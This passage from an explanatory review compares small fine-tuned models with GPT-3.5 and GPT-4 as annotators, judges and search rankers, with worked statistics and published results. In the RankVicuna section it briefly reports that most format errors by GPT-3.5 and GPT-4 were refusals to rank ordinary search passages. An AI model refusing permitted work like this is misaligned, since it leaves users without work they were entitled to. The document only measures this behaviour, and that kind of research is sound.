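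If the model gives probabilities, the researcher can also choose a threshold, the probability above which a post gets a label. A lower threshold for "against" finds more opponents of data centres but also mislabels more of the other posts. The researcher should set the threshold on validation items with realistic shares of each class, never on the test set. A new threshold cannot help if the model often gives higher scores to the wrong items, a problem Alderete and colleagues found when they tested their classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of requests.

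Then the researcher freezes the substitute by saving the exact model file, prompt, thresholds and software versions, and runs the final test once. If researchers try to improve the model after seeing the result, they need new test items, because the old ones have influenced its development.

### A complete example from August 2026

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for nearly all of these steps. The goal was a small model that runs on an ordinary processor and recognises seven kinds of harm in requests to a chatbot, such as self-harm and hate speech. The teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B, is an open-weight model, so the study did not replace a commercial annotator, but the procedure would be much the same with GPT-4 as the teacher.

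They chose the teacher by comparing candidates on their gold-labelled benchmark. Llama Guard 3 8B had the highest macro-F1, 0.517, and the fewest false alarms. The 1-billion-parameter version found hardly any cases in two of the rarer categories. The 8B model labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets in just under eight hours on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

The benchmark has 6,361 prompts, of which 5,761 are harmful and 600 harmless. Many of the harmless ones look harmful. The team removed exact copies of benchmark prompts from the training data. They took the gold labels from the original sources, not from the teacher, so that they would measure accuracy rather than agreement with the teacher. However, they had to map the sources' categories onto their own seven, and they did not check the result against human judgement. They also used the same benchmark to choose the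 teacher and to report its score, which gives the teacher a slight advantage over the students.

The table shows the teacher and three of the six students. The reference prompts come from AILuminate, a public benchmark for AI safety, and the adversarial prompts are worded to get past a filter.

| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, reference prompts | Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | False alarms on harmless prompts |
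|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 with LoRA | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% |
| Word and letter counts with logistic regression | – | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% |

The students come close to the teacher, but the teacher is not very accurate. The simplest student, which only counts short sequences of words and letters, scores highest of the students on the reference prompts. It also flags a quarter of the harmless prompts, an error the team could detect only because they had included harmless prompts.

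Da Cruz Filho and colleagues then retrained their smallest network, with about 4 million parameters, leaving out one part of the training method at a time. Only removing class rebalancing had a clear effect. About two thirds of the training prompts were safe and only about 1,300 concerned self-harm, so the team gave rare classes more weight, as Meher did with hijackings. Each positive example was weighted by the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples in its category, up to a maximum of 12. The weight for self-harm was about 8.6. Without the weights, macro-F1 on the reference prompts fell from 0.422 to 0.251, and F1 for self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196.

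They also corrected two recurring errors in the teacher's labels. One was that the teacher often missed personal data in a dataset made up entirely of such data. Leaving out the corrections changed macro-F1 by 0.02. This difference could be due to chance, since they trained each version once and the same network had scored 0.451 in the main comparison.

The large effect of the weights partly depends on the threshold, which stayed at 0.5 throughout. If a prompt has a true probability p of belonging to a category and positive examples have weight w, the training loss is lowest when the network's output is wp/(wp + 1 − p). With the self-harm weight of 8.6, this output passes 0.5 once p is above about 10%, whereas the unweighted network flags a prompt only when p is above 50%. Lowering the unweighted network's threshold might have recovered much of the performance lost by removing the weights.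 The team had a good reason to leave the thresholds alone, because their development set contained no harmless prompts and would have favoured thresholds that were too low. But their experiment can't show whether the weights achieved anything that a lower threshold would not have.

The recipe also shows why the final test should use the exact model file that will be used for labelling. When the team converted the Qwen student to an 8-bit format, which takes less memory, its macro-F1 on the reference prompts fell from 0.503 to 0.467.

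### How many test items are enough?

If an annotator has accuracy a on n randomly chosen items, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is approximately

a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n).

At 90% accuracy, 200 test items give a 95% confidence interval of about ±4 percentage points, and 1,000 items give about ±2. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

Results for rare classes are much less certain. The invented test set in the first section has 200 posts, of which only 20 favour data centres. The substitute finds 12 of those 20, a recall of 60% with an interval of about ±21 points. The interval for macro-F1 has no equally simple formula, so researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw a sample of the same size from the test items, allowing repeats, calculate its macro-F1, and do this a thousand times or more. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Da Cruz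 Filho and colleagues got an interval of 0.524 to 0.586 for their teacher on 1,176 reference prompts.

The researcher should compare the original model and the substitute on the same posts. Some posts are hard for nearly every annotator, and with two separate samples, one model could get more of them by chance. When both models label the same posts, the difference in accuracy comes only from the posts that exactly one of them labels correctly.

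McNemar's test uses these posts. Let b be the number that only the original model labels correctly and c the number that only the substitute labels correctly. If the two are equally accurate, b and c should be about the same. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the original model is right on 184 of 200 posts and the substitute on 174, with b = 15 and c = 5. Then χ² = 100/20 = 5, which is significant. A test that treats the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.10 and would miss the difference. When b + c is small, it is safer to calculate the exact probability of such an uneven split, which here gives p = 0.04.

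Kurniawan and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare their teachers. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-nano each labelled 825 of the 1,000 tweets correctly, and the test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.92). GPT-4o-mini labelled 785 correctly, significantly fewer than either. Llama had a higher F1, but McNemar's test compares accuracy. To compare two annotators on F1, researchers can bootstrap the difference between their scores, using the same resampled items for both. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) used this method to compare the best classification head with the best generated labels on patent texts. The interval for the head's advantage ran from −1 to +5 points of F1, so they did not claim that the head was better.

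To show that a substitute is about as accurate as the original model, the researcher must check that the whole interval for the difference in accuracy lies within a margin set in advance, as with the backup models in the previous section. Alderete and colleagues used a two-point margin and a 90% interval to compare their training methods. Suppose the substitute and the original are equally accurate but, as in the invented test set, one is right and the other is wrong on 5% of the items. The researcher then needs about 1,070 gold-labelled items for an 80% chance of showing that their accuracies are within two points of each other, or about 170 items if the margin is five points.

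## How close did models built on Vicuna come to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4?

In 2023, three groups fine-tuned Vicuna to do work that researchers had been giving to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Two of the models were judges that compared chatbot answers, and the third sorted search results. On tests that resembled their training data, they came within a few points of the GPT models or scored higher, except on one judge's test that counted ties. The gap depends heavily on how the researchers treated ties and which version of GPT-4 they used.

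### The Vicuna-13B judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied how well GPT-4 can replace people who compare chatbot answers. Their human votes came from Chatbot Arena and MT-bench. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer or a tie. MT-bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared models' answers to these questions.

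In an appendix, the team tried Vicuna-13B as a cheaper judge. Without further training, it was nearly useless. It was supposed to give its verdict in a fixed format, but it often wrote an ordinary sentence that the script could not read. Depending on the prompt, 22.5% to 78.8% of its outputs were unreadable.

The team then fine-tuned Vicuna on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and used another 2,000 to choose the training settings. They had the model pick one of three labels for each pair of answers (first is better, second is better, or tie) instead of writing text, so every output could be parsed. The votes came from people, so the judge was not distilled from GPT-4.

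A judge should give the same verdict whichever answer comes first. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, and each judge compared the two answers in both orders. Order consistency is the share of pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

| Judge | Order consistency | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unreadable |
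|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, untuned | 15.0% | 53.8% | 8.8% | 22.5% |
| Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned | 65.0% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0% |

Another prompt, which renamed the two chatbots, raised the untuned model's order consistency to 16.2%, its best result. Fine-tuning raised it to 65.0%, and little of that improvement came from making the output readable, since the untuned model in the table was consistent on only 19% of pairs even when unreadable outputs were excluded. The fine-tuned judge and GPT-4 were each consistent on 52 of the 80 pairs, but with so few pairs the 95% interval for each figure is about ±10 percentage points.

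Order consistency also depends on how close in quality the answers are. Two answers from the same model are often about equally good, so a small preference for the first position can decide the verdict. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its order consistency was 98.8%. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, since one that calls every pair a tie has an order consistency of 100%. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's order consistency to 77.5% by adding three worked examples to the prompt, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

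### What happens when ties are dropped

The fine-tuned judge agreed with the human votes 56.8% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. When Zheng and colleagues left out ties, the figures rose to 85.5% and 87%, and they concluded that the model had strong potential as a cheap replacement.

Most of the gap disappears because dropping ties removes the comparisons a judge could not decide, and a weaker judge usually has more of these. In the main experiments, the commercial judges saw each pair in both orders, and the team counted a reversed verdict as a tie. Dropping ties therefore also removes the pairs with reversed verdicts, so accuracy is measured only on pairs that the judge handled consistently.

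The appendix does not give the number of comparisons left for the Vicuna judge, but the team published these numbers for three commercial models on about 3,060 Chatbot Arena votes. The last column below, calculated from the other figures, is the share of all comparisons in which the judge and the voter chose the same winner.

| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Comparisons left | Same winner, share of all comparisons |
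|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 | 42% |
| Claude v1 | 53% | 84% | 1,475 | 40% |

GPT-4's lead over Claude is 11 points with ties and 3 points without them. But GPT-4 chose the voter's winner in 55% of all comparisons, while Claude did so in only 40%. Excluding ties also raises the agreement expected from random guessing from 33% to 50%, which leaves less room for judges to differ. The figures with ties, 56.8% and 66%, are therefore more useful to a researcher who needs a verdict on every pair. Even two human voters agreed only 63% of the time with ties, compared with 81% without, on the opening questions of MT-bench.

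It is unclear which votes the team used to test the Vicuna judge. The appendix refers to a dataset of 3,000 votes from the main part of the paper, which contains two datasets of about that size. The GPT-4 figures do not show which one was used, because 66% is its agreement with the MT-bench voters and 87% is its agreement with Chatbot Arena visitors. If the test used MT-bench, GPT-4 was nine points ahead of Vicuna with ties and half a point behind without them (85% against 85.5%). If it used Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 was seven points ahead with ties and one and a half ahead without them. In that case, the test votes came from the same pool of about 30,000 as the training votes, and the appendix mentions no step to keep them apart.

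### JudgeLM, a distilled judge

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained Vicuna on GPT-4's verdicts instead of human votes. They collected 105,000 questions and instructions, took answers from 11 open models and drew a random pair of answers for each question. GPT-4 scored both answers and explained its scores. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned versions of Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of these judgements and kept 5,000 for validation.

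JudgeLM scores each answer and then writes an explanation. The higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie. Without the explanations, the 7B model judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics cards. Having the model write the explanation first made almost no difference to its agreement with GPT-4.

The team used three methods to make the judge more reliable, and tested them by training the 7B model on 3,500 judgements. *Swap augmentation* adds copies of training examples with the two answers and their scores in reverse order, so the model cannot learn that the first answer tends to score higher. This raised order consistency from 73.5% to 78.9%, but agreement with the teacher only from 75.9% to 76.5%.

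*Reference support* puts a reference answer in the prompt, so that the judge does not have to rely on facts learned in training. GPT-4 judged all the pairs again with the reference answers, and the team trained the 7B model on these new judgements. The model's agreement with GPT-4 was 80.2%, more than four points higher than without references. However, GPT-4's scores for most pairs changed when it was given the reference, so the two figures appear to measure agreement with different sets of verdicts. The team also drew the pairs from a pool of 12 answers that included the reference. If all 12 were equally likely to be drawn, one pair in six contained the reference, and the judge could pick the winner in such a pair by finding the answer identical to the reference.

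A model trained only with references may do badly without them, and a model trained only without them may do badly when the prompt includes them. The model trained without references had a teacher agreement of 73.1% when the prompt included them, lower than when it did not. *Reference drop* removes the reference from randomly chosen training examples so the model learns both formats. With this method, teacher agreement was 76.9% without references and 80.4% with them.

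Zhu and colleagues also varied the model size and the number of judgements, this time without any of the three methods. The table shows agreement with the teacher.

| Model size | 3,500 judgements | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 75.9% | 78.9% | 81.4% | 83.7% |
| 13B | 80.6% | 83.2% | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| 33B | 85.4% | 87.5% | 88.8% | 90.1% |

Model size mattered more than the amount of data. The 33B model trained on 3,500 judgements agreed with GPT-4 more often than the 7B model trained on 100,000. More data helped the 7B model most, raising its agreement by almost eight points, compared with less than five for the 33B model.

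The highest agreement with GPT-4, 90.1%, came from a model trained without the three methods. With all three, the 33B model agreed with GPT-4 on 89.0% of pairs when it had no references. All three model sizes lost between one and three points of agreement but gained order consistency, which rose from 87.9% to 91.4% for the 33B model. The loss of agreement may be acceptable, because GPT-4's own order consistency on these pairs was 85.8%, and a judge that copied it perfectly would also copy its inconsistencies. Zheng and colleagues measured a much lower order consistency for GPT-4, 65.0%, most likely because two answers from GPT-3.5 differ less in quality than two random answers.

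JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 over 90% of the time on pairs like those in its training data. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the 82% agreement among people on MT-bench. The comparison doesn't show that JudgeLM predicts human preferences better than another person would, because the 90% measures agreement with GPT-4 and the two figures come from different questions.

### Did JudgeLM beat its teacher?

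Zhu and colleagues tested JudgeLM against human labels from *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Three trained annotators had labelled each of the test's 999 pairs of answers, which came from five small models. Wang and colleagues had started with about 2,500 pairs and removed those on which the annotators disagreed strongly, which probably makes the test easier. JudgeLM had not been trained on any of this data, and about half of the tasks were of kinds missing from its own validation set.

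JudgeLM-33B matched the human label on 75.2% of the pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that a specialised student model can outperform its teacher. But they took GPT-4's figure from the PandaLM paper, and it partly reflects how that paper handled ties. In that paper, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. This gave GPT-4 330 ties, while people had labelled only 105 pairs as ties. At least 225 of its verdicts were therefore wrong, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 77%. If JudgeLM judged each pair only once, as its design allows, it did not have this disadvantage.

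Two later studies used the same test. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) included a newer GPT-4, from November 2023. Fine-tuned judges did much worse on that study's other tests. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared older judges with one of their own in *FairJudge*. PandaLM-7B in the table is a judge that Wang and colleagues made by fine-tuning LLaMA on GPT-3.5's verdicts.

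| Judge | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Zhu and colleagues, 2023 | Huang and colleagues, 2024 | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 59.3% | – | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| JudgeLM-7B | – | 65.1% | 68.2% | 66.8% |
| JudgeLM-33B | – | 75.2% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% | – | 64.4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | – | 75.8% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | – | – | – | 70.1% |
| FairJudge-8B | – | – | – | 76.8% |

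The newer GPT-4 scored 75.8%, which is six more of the 999 pairs than JudgeLM-33B. The 95% interval for either score is almost ±3 points, so the difference is too small to show which model is better. The claim that JudgeLM beat GPT-4 therefore holds only against the older GPT-4 result.

The newer version may not explain all of GPT-4's improvement. PandaLM-7B is a downloadable model and should not have changed between the studies, yet its accuracy ranges from 59.3% to 69.0%. Wang and colleagues also counted its conflicting verdicts as ties, which gave it 297 ties, so a different rule for ties could account for much of this range. Two judges can therefore be compared reliably only if one team has tested both under the same rules, and none of these four studies did this for JudgeLM-33B and GPT-4.

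Open models have improved since. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored higher than JudgeLM-7B without any training as a judge. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a related Qwen model on 16,000 examples built from judgements in JudgeLM's format, which raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 76.8%. That is slightly higher than the accuracy of JudgeLM-33B, which has four times as many parameters. But the far larger DeepSeek-V3 scored only 64.8%, so a generally more capable model does not always agree more with these annotators.

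### RankVicuna and RankZephyr

*RankVicuna* (Pradeep, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, 2023) replaced GPT-3.5 with Vicuna for sorting search results. A fast search method first finds 100 passages for a query, and the language model puts the most relevant ones at the top. The model receives 20 passages at a time and returns their numbers in the new order. This window of 20 moves ten places along the list after each request, so covering all 100 passages takes nine requests.

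Pradeep and colleagues trained a 7B version of Vicuna on GPT-3.5's orderings of 20 passages for each of 100,000 queries. They first removed the outputs that had missing or repeated passages or the wrong format, about 12% of the total. They used no human relevance labels. Without this training, Vicuna often returned the passages in the order it had received them.

For the test, they used queries from the 2019 and 2020 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where human assessors had graded passages by relevance. They measured the quality of the first ten results with nDCG@10, the normalised discounted cumulative gain. If g<sub>i</sub> is the relevance grade of the passage in position i, then

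DCG@10 = Σ<sub>i=1</sub><sup>10</sup> g<sub>i</sub> / log<sub>2</sub>(i + 1),

and nDCG@10 is this sum divided by the highest value that any ordering could reach. A passage in third place counts half as much as it would in first place, and a perfect ordering scores 1. In the table below, BM25, a keyword search method, had found the 100 passages.

| Ordering by | nDCG@10, TREC 2019 | nDCG@10, TREC 2020 |
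|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.506 | 0.480 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.686 | 0.620 |
| RankVicuna | 0.668 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4 | 0.750 | 0.704 |

RankVicuna did slightly worse than its teacher, GPT-3.5, on the 2019 test and better on the 2020 test, and GPT-4 was ahead of both. The two tests have only 97 queries in total, so RankVicuna's small differences from GPT-3.5 could be due to chance. All 873 of RankVicuna's responses were complete and readable, whereas GPT-3.5 made about 34 format errors and GPT-4 about 43, most of them refusals to rank the passages.

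The order of the input matters in this task too. BM25 usually places relevant passages near the top, so a model can do fairly well by changing little. Pradeep and colleagues therefore added training examples with shuffled passages, much as Zhu and colleagues swapped answers. When they shuffled the 100 passages in the test, the score of a version trained without shuffling fell from 0.642 to 0.529 on the 2020 queries, while RankVicuna's stayed at about 0.65. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.620 to 0.552 in a later test by the same team. However, when the passages came from a better search method and were in their normal order, RankVicuna scored slightly lower on the 2019 queries (0.746) than the version trained without shuffling (0.765).

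Later in 2023, the team replaced Vicuna with Zephyr, another open 7B model. *RankZephyr* (Pradeep, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, 2023) describes training it first on GPT-3.5's orderings and then on GPT-4's orderings for 5,000 queries. On the BM25 passages, RankZephyr scored 0.742 on the 2019 test set and 0.709 on the 2020 set, about level with GPT-4. A smaller experiment suggests that much of the improvement came from using GPT-4's orderings. Training on them for just 1,000 queries raised the 2020 score from 0.669 to 0.719.

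With passages from a better search method, RankZephyr scored higher than GPT-4 on both sets of queries, with 0.816 to GPT-4's 0.708 on the 2020 set. These tests use the same collection of passages as the training data. On four other test sets, whose passages and queries were not in its training data, RankZephyr scored between 0.01 and 0.05 lower than GPT-4. RankVicuna did worse still on unfamiliar material, scoring 0.582 on the 2022 TREC queries, compared with 0.669 for RankZephyr and 0.718 for GPT-4.

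## How accurate are substitutes in social science, medicine and safety testing?

In social science and medicine, a small fine-tuned model usually scores within a few points of the commercial model it would replace, and sometimes scores higher. The difference depends on who made the training labels, how many there were, and how well the researchers prompted the commercial model. There is less evidence on fine-tuned models that judge whether a chatbot has complied with a harmful request, and their results are worse.

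### GPT-4's labels and human labels

Pangakis and Wolken took their 14 tasks from five published studies. The tasks included identifying speeches about immigration in the US Congress, manifesto sentences about the future, and tweets that criticise a scientific paper. Every task was a yes-or-no question, and the answer was yes for 16% of the texts on average. The human labels came from password-protected archives, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen them in training.

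They fine-tuned each small model once on human labels for 1,000 texts and once on GPT-4's labels. The table shows medians over the 14 tasks. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and RoBERTa is a variant with different pretraining.

| Annotator | Training labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| BERT | GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
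| BERT | Human | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| DistilBERT | Human | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa | GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa | Human | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

BERT trained on GPT-4's labels had the same median F1 as GPT-4, and training on human labels raised it by only 0.03. However, the difference between the two sets of labels varied widely by task. BERT did better with human labels on eight tasks and with GPT-4's labels on four, and it tied on two. In recognising references to political groups in headlines and social media posts, BERT scored 0.62 with human labels and 0.34 with GPT-4's. GPT-4 scored only 0.43 on that task, so checking its labels against gold labels would have revealed the problem before any training.

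Models with similar F1 scores can also make opposite errors. Suppose 160 of 1,000 texts are positive. At the median precision and recall, BERT trained on GPT-4's labels would find 118 of them and wrongly flag 119 other texts. BERT trained on human labels would find 86 and wrongly flag 36. Pangakis and Wolken therefore recommend GPT-4's labels for tasks where missing a positive text is worse than flagging a negative one.

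BERT performed better when trained on 1,000 GPT-4 labels than on 250 human labels, with a median F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.34. Rare classes explain much of this gap. In one task, fewer than 3% of the test texts mention race or ethnicity, and at that rate 250 training texts would contain only six or seven examples. BERT found none of the positive test texts in that task when trained on 250 human labels, but found 77% of them when trained on 1,000 GPT-4 labels.

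Removing training texts that GPT-4 labeled inconsistently did not improve BERT's performance. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each text three times and dropped those whose labels varied, about 250 of 1,250 training texts per task. The consistent labels were much more accurate, but BERT's average F1 fell by 0.004. The smaller training set may have cancelled out the benefit, or most of the harm may come from errors that GPT-4 makes every time, which this filter cannot detect.

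Larger student models do not necessarily copy GPT-4 better. Mistral 7B, an open model about 60 times the size of BERT, had a median F1 0.12 lower when trained on GPT-4's labels than when trained on human labels.

The design gives human labels some advantage. The human training labels and the test labels come from the same coding projects, so a model trained on human labels can learn the coders' habits, including questionable ones, and score higher for repeating them. GPT-4 was given only the written instructions and whatever changes Pangakis and Wolken made to the prompt.

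### Can a larger number of model labels make up for their errors?

Researchers can afford many more labels from a model than from people, so comparing equal numbers of each may understate the value of model labels. Kurniawan and colleagues trained four small models, including CTI-BERT, on their cybersecurity tweets. Across the four, human labels gave an F1 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than the same number of labels from Llama 3.3 70B. With 7.6 times as many Llama labels, the gap narrowed to between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

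The gap amounts to a small number of tweets. It was largest for CTI-BERT, which made about 12 more errors on the 400 test tweets when trained on all of Llama's labels than when trained on the human labels. Each result is an average of five training runs, and all four models showed the same pattern. But the models shared one test set, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate tests would be.

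Three of the four models had a lower F1 when trained on the human and Llama labels together than when trained on the human labels alone. Human labels made up only about 12% of the combined set, so Llama's errors may have outweighed their benefit. Giving the human labels more weight, or training on them last, might have worked better.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the tweets rather than the labels. The human-labelled training and test sets excluded tweets the experts disagreed on, whereas Llama's training tweets had no such filter and probably included more ambiguous cases. Pangakis and Wolken avoided this problem by using the same texts for both kinds of label.

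On 400 other gold-labelled tweets, the students still did well compared with the large models. Llama had an F1 of 0.923 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano 0.914, while the students trained on all of Llama's labels scored 0.924 to 0.933 and those trained on human labels 0.935 to 0.954. Comparing the candidate teachers and labelling the 11,451 tweets cost less than $0.70 in total, so cost was no barrier to labelling more.

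### How accuracy grows with human labels

Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned open models on varying numbers of human labels for 11 tasks with tweets and news articles, mostly about content moderation. The accuracy of one model, Google's FLAN-T5 XL, rose by an average of 7.7% after training on 50 labels and 12.4% after 100. With about 250 labels, it came close to untuned GPT-3.5. At its best, it matched or beat untuned GPT-3.5 on every task except deciding whether tweets from 2023 presented content moderation as a problem or a solution. Fine-tuned open models could also match or beat untuned GPT-4.

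LLaMA-1 became less accurate on some tasks with very small training sets and recovered at around 250 labels, the number that Alizadeh and colleagues recommend for open models. Some of their test sets had only about 100 items, where an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about ±8 points. As with the cybersecurity tweets, the test also left out texts on which the human annotators disagreed.

When GPT-3.5 was also fine-tuned, its accuracy rose by 15.7% with 50 labels and 19.1% with 100, and it stayed ahead of the fine-tuned open models. A team that wanted only the highest accuracy would have fine-tuned GPT-3.5, at the risk of losing access to the model later.

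In *Rethinking Scale*, Carammia, Iacus and Porro (2024) used Llama 2 7B as the substitute. The task was to assign questions asked by members of the European Parliament between 1994 and 2021 to one of 19 policy areas, such as health or agriculture. Models suggested the training labels, and people rejected the wrong ones.

| Annotator | Requests per question | Test questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
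| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 1 | 424 | 37.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 1,272 questions | 1 | 424 | 74.8% |
| GPT-4, one choice from 19 areas | 1 | 1,964 | 36.6% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 20 | 1,964 | 75.8% |

The fine-tuned model is twice as accurate as GPT-4 with a simple prompt, but one point behind GPT-4 with a step-by-step method. In that method, GPT-4 first looked for a suitable subtopic within each of the 19 areas, then chose among the areas that had one. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 did no better than the far smaller untuned Llama, which suggests that the prompt limited its accuracy. The step-by-step result is therefore the fairer comparison for accuracy, but it takes 20 requests, while the fine-tuned model needs one.

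GPT-4 and the substitute labelled different sets of questions, and the 95% interval for the difference between their scores runs from about 6 points in GPT-4's favour to 3 points in the substitute's. If people checked the test labels the same way as the training labels, they may have been inclined to accept GPT-4's suggestions. Both scores are still respectable for this task, because trained coders agreed on a sample of 134 questions with a kappa of only 0.66.

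Carammia and colleagues found no benefit from increasing the training set from 1,272 to 1,962 questions. The extra training mainly helped the model fit questions it had already seen. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 75% to over 80%, but accuracy on new questions was 74.2%.

A much larger increase in training data did help on their other task, where the model suggested up to three subject categories for each dataset in Harvard's research archive from its title and description. An answer counted as correct if at least one category was right. Untuned Llama 2 7B succeeded on 54.4% of 32,619 test datasets. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples raised this to 84.8%, about the same as the untuned 70B model, and fine-tuning on 76,110 raised it to 94.6%. This test did not include GPT-4.

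Carammia and colleagues also labelled tweets for 46 aspects of well-being and found that fine-tuning improved newer Llama models less than Llama 2. They suggest that models pretrained on more text are harder to change. A simpler explanation is that a model that starts with a better score has less room to improve.

### Pathology and imaging reports

Medical researchers often build databases by having students read reports and fill in tables. *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) presents Strata, software built to automate this. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on human labels for four sets of reports. For a breast pathology report, for example, the model had to state which tissue the pathologist examined, whether each side had cancer, and which types.

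Their main measure was exact-match accuracy, the share of reports for which every requested item is correct. This is much stricter than accuracy per item. If each report has ten items and each item is independently correct 97% of the time, only 74% of reports are completely correct.

| Reports | Training reports | Test reports | Second annotator | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
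|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast pathology | 391 | 294 | 75.5% | 84.0% | 42.9% | 91.5% |
| Kidney pathology | 95 | 72 | 83.3% | 80.6% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Prostate MRI | 172 | 130 | 83.1% | 93.1% | 28.5% | 91.5% |
| Bone marrow pathology | 289 | 218 | 85.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 89.4% |
| Average | – | – | 81.9% | 86.1% | 55.8% | 90.0% |

The fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 by an average of four points, mostly because it got about 22 more of the 294 breast reports right. On the other three sets, the two models differed by two to six reports, and GPT-4 was ahead on prostate MRI. The prompts put GPT-4 at a slight disadvantage, since Liu and colleagues had written them to get the best results from the open models. The European Parliament questions show how much a better prompt can matter.

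The model may not really fill in these tables better than a trained medical student, because the first annotator's labels were the standard of correctness and the model had learned from labels of the same kind. Where a report was ambiguous, the model could have learned the first annotator's preferred reading, while the second annotator had to decide independently. Liu and colleagues reviewed the disagreements between the two annotators and attributed 39% to ambiguous reports.

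They attributed another 49% to human error. In long breast reports, annotators often missed that the sample included a lymph node, and in kidney reports they confused left and right. The model matched the first annotator on the tissue source in 99.0% of breast reports, compared with 87.8% for the second annotator. Some of the model's lead therefore probably reflects real accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model was "non-inferior" to the second annotator, meaning worse by no more than a chosen margin. The model passed on all four sets, and GPT-4 passed on all but the kidney reports. However, they derived the margin from the size of the test set, so smaller sets had wider margins. On the smallest set, with 72 kidney reports, a model could be up to 13.5 points worse and still pass.

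The model reached the second annotator's accuracy with only 100 labeled breast, 95 kidney, 43 prostate and 72 bone marrow reports, and training took one to three hours on one graphics card. A single model shared across all four sets did worse than separate models, with an average accuracy of 85.5% and only 73.6% on the kidney reports. LoRA was extremely sensitive to the learning rate here, and average accuracy fell from 89.3% to 5.0% when the rate was increased tenfold.

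### Negation in radiology reports

An alert system that searches radiology reports for the word "fracture" will also flag reports that say "no fracture". In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise these negated findings in reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. They tested the models on 12 alert words, including "fracture", "tumor" and "bleeding", in 1,200 reports. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 reports and agreed closely (kappa 0.957), so there is little doubt about which labels are correct.

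The team trained three small models on up to 4,200 reports. The labels came from people, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. Each large model's prompt included ten labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores after training on the full set. ALBERT is a BERT variant that reuses its parameters between layers, and Bio_ClinicalBERT is a version pretrained on medical texts.

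| Annotator | Human labels | GPT-5.3 Chat labels | Gemma 4 labels | Qwen3.6-Plus labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.985 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.924 |
| ALBERT | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.947 |
| Bio_ClinicalBERT | 0.984 | 0.969 | 0.963 | 0.967 |
| The large model itself | – | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.950 |

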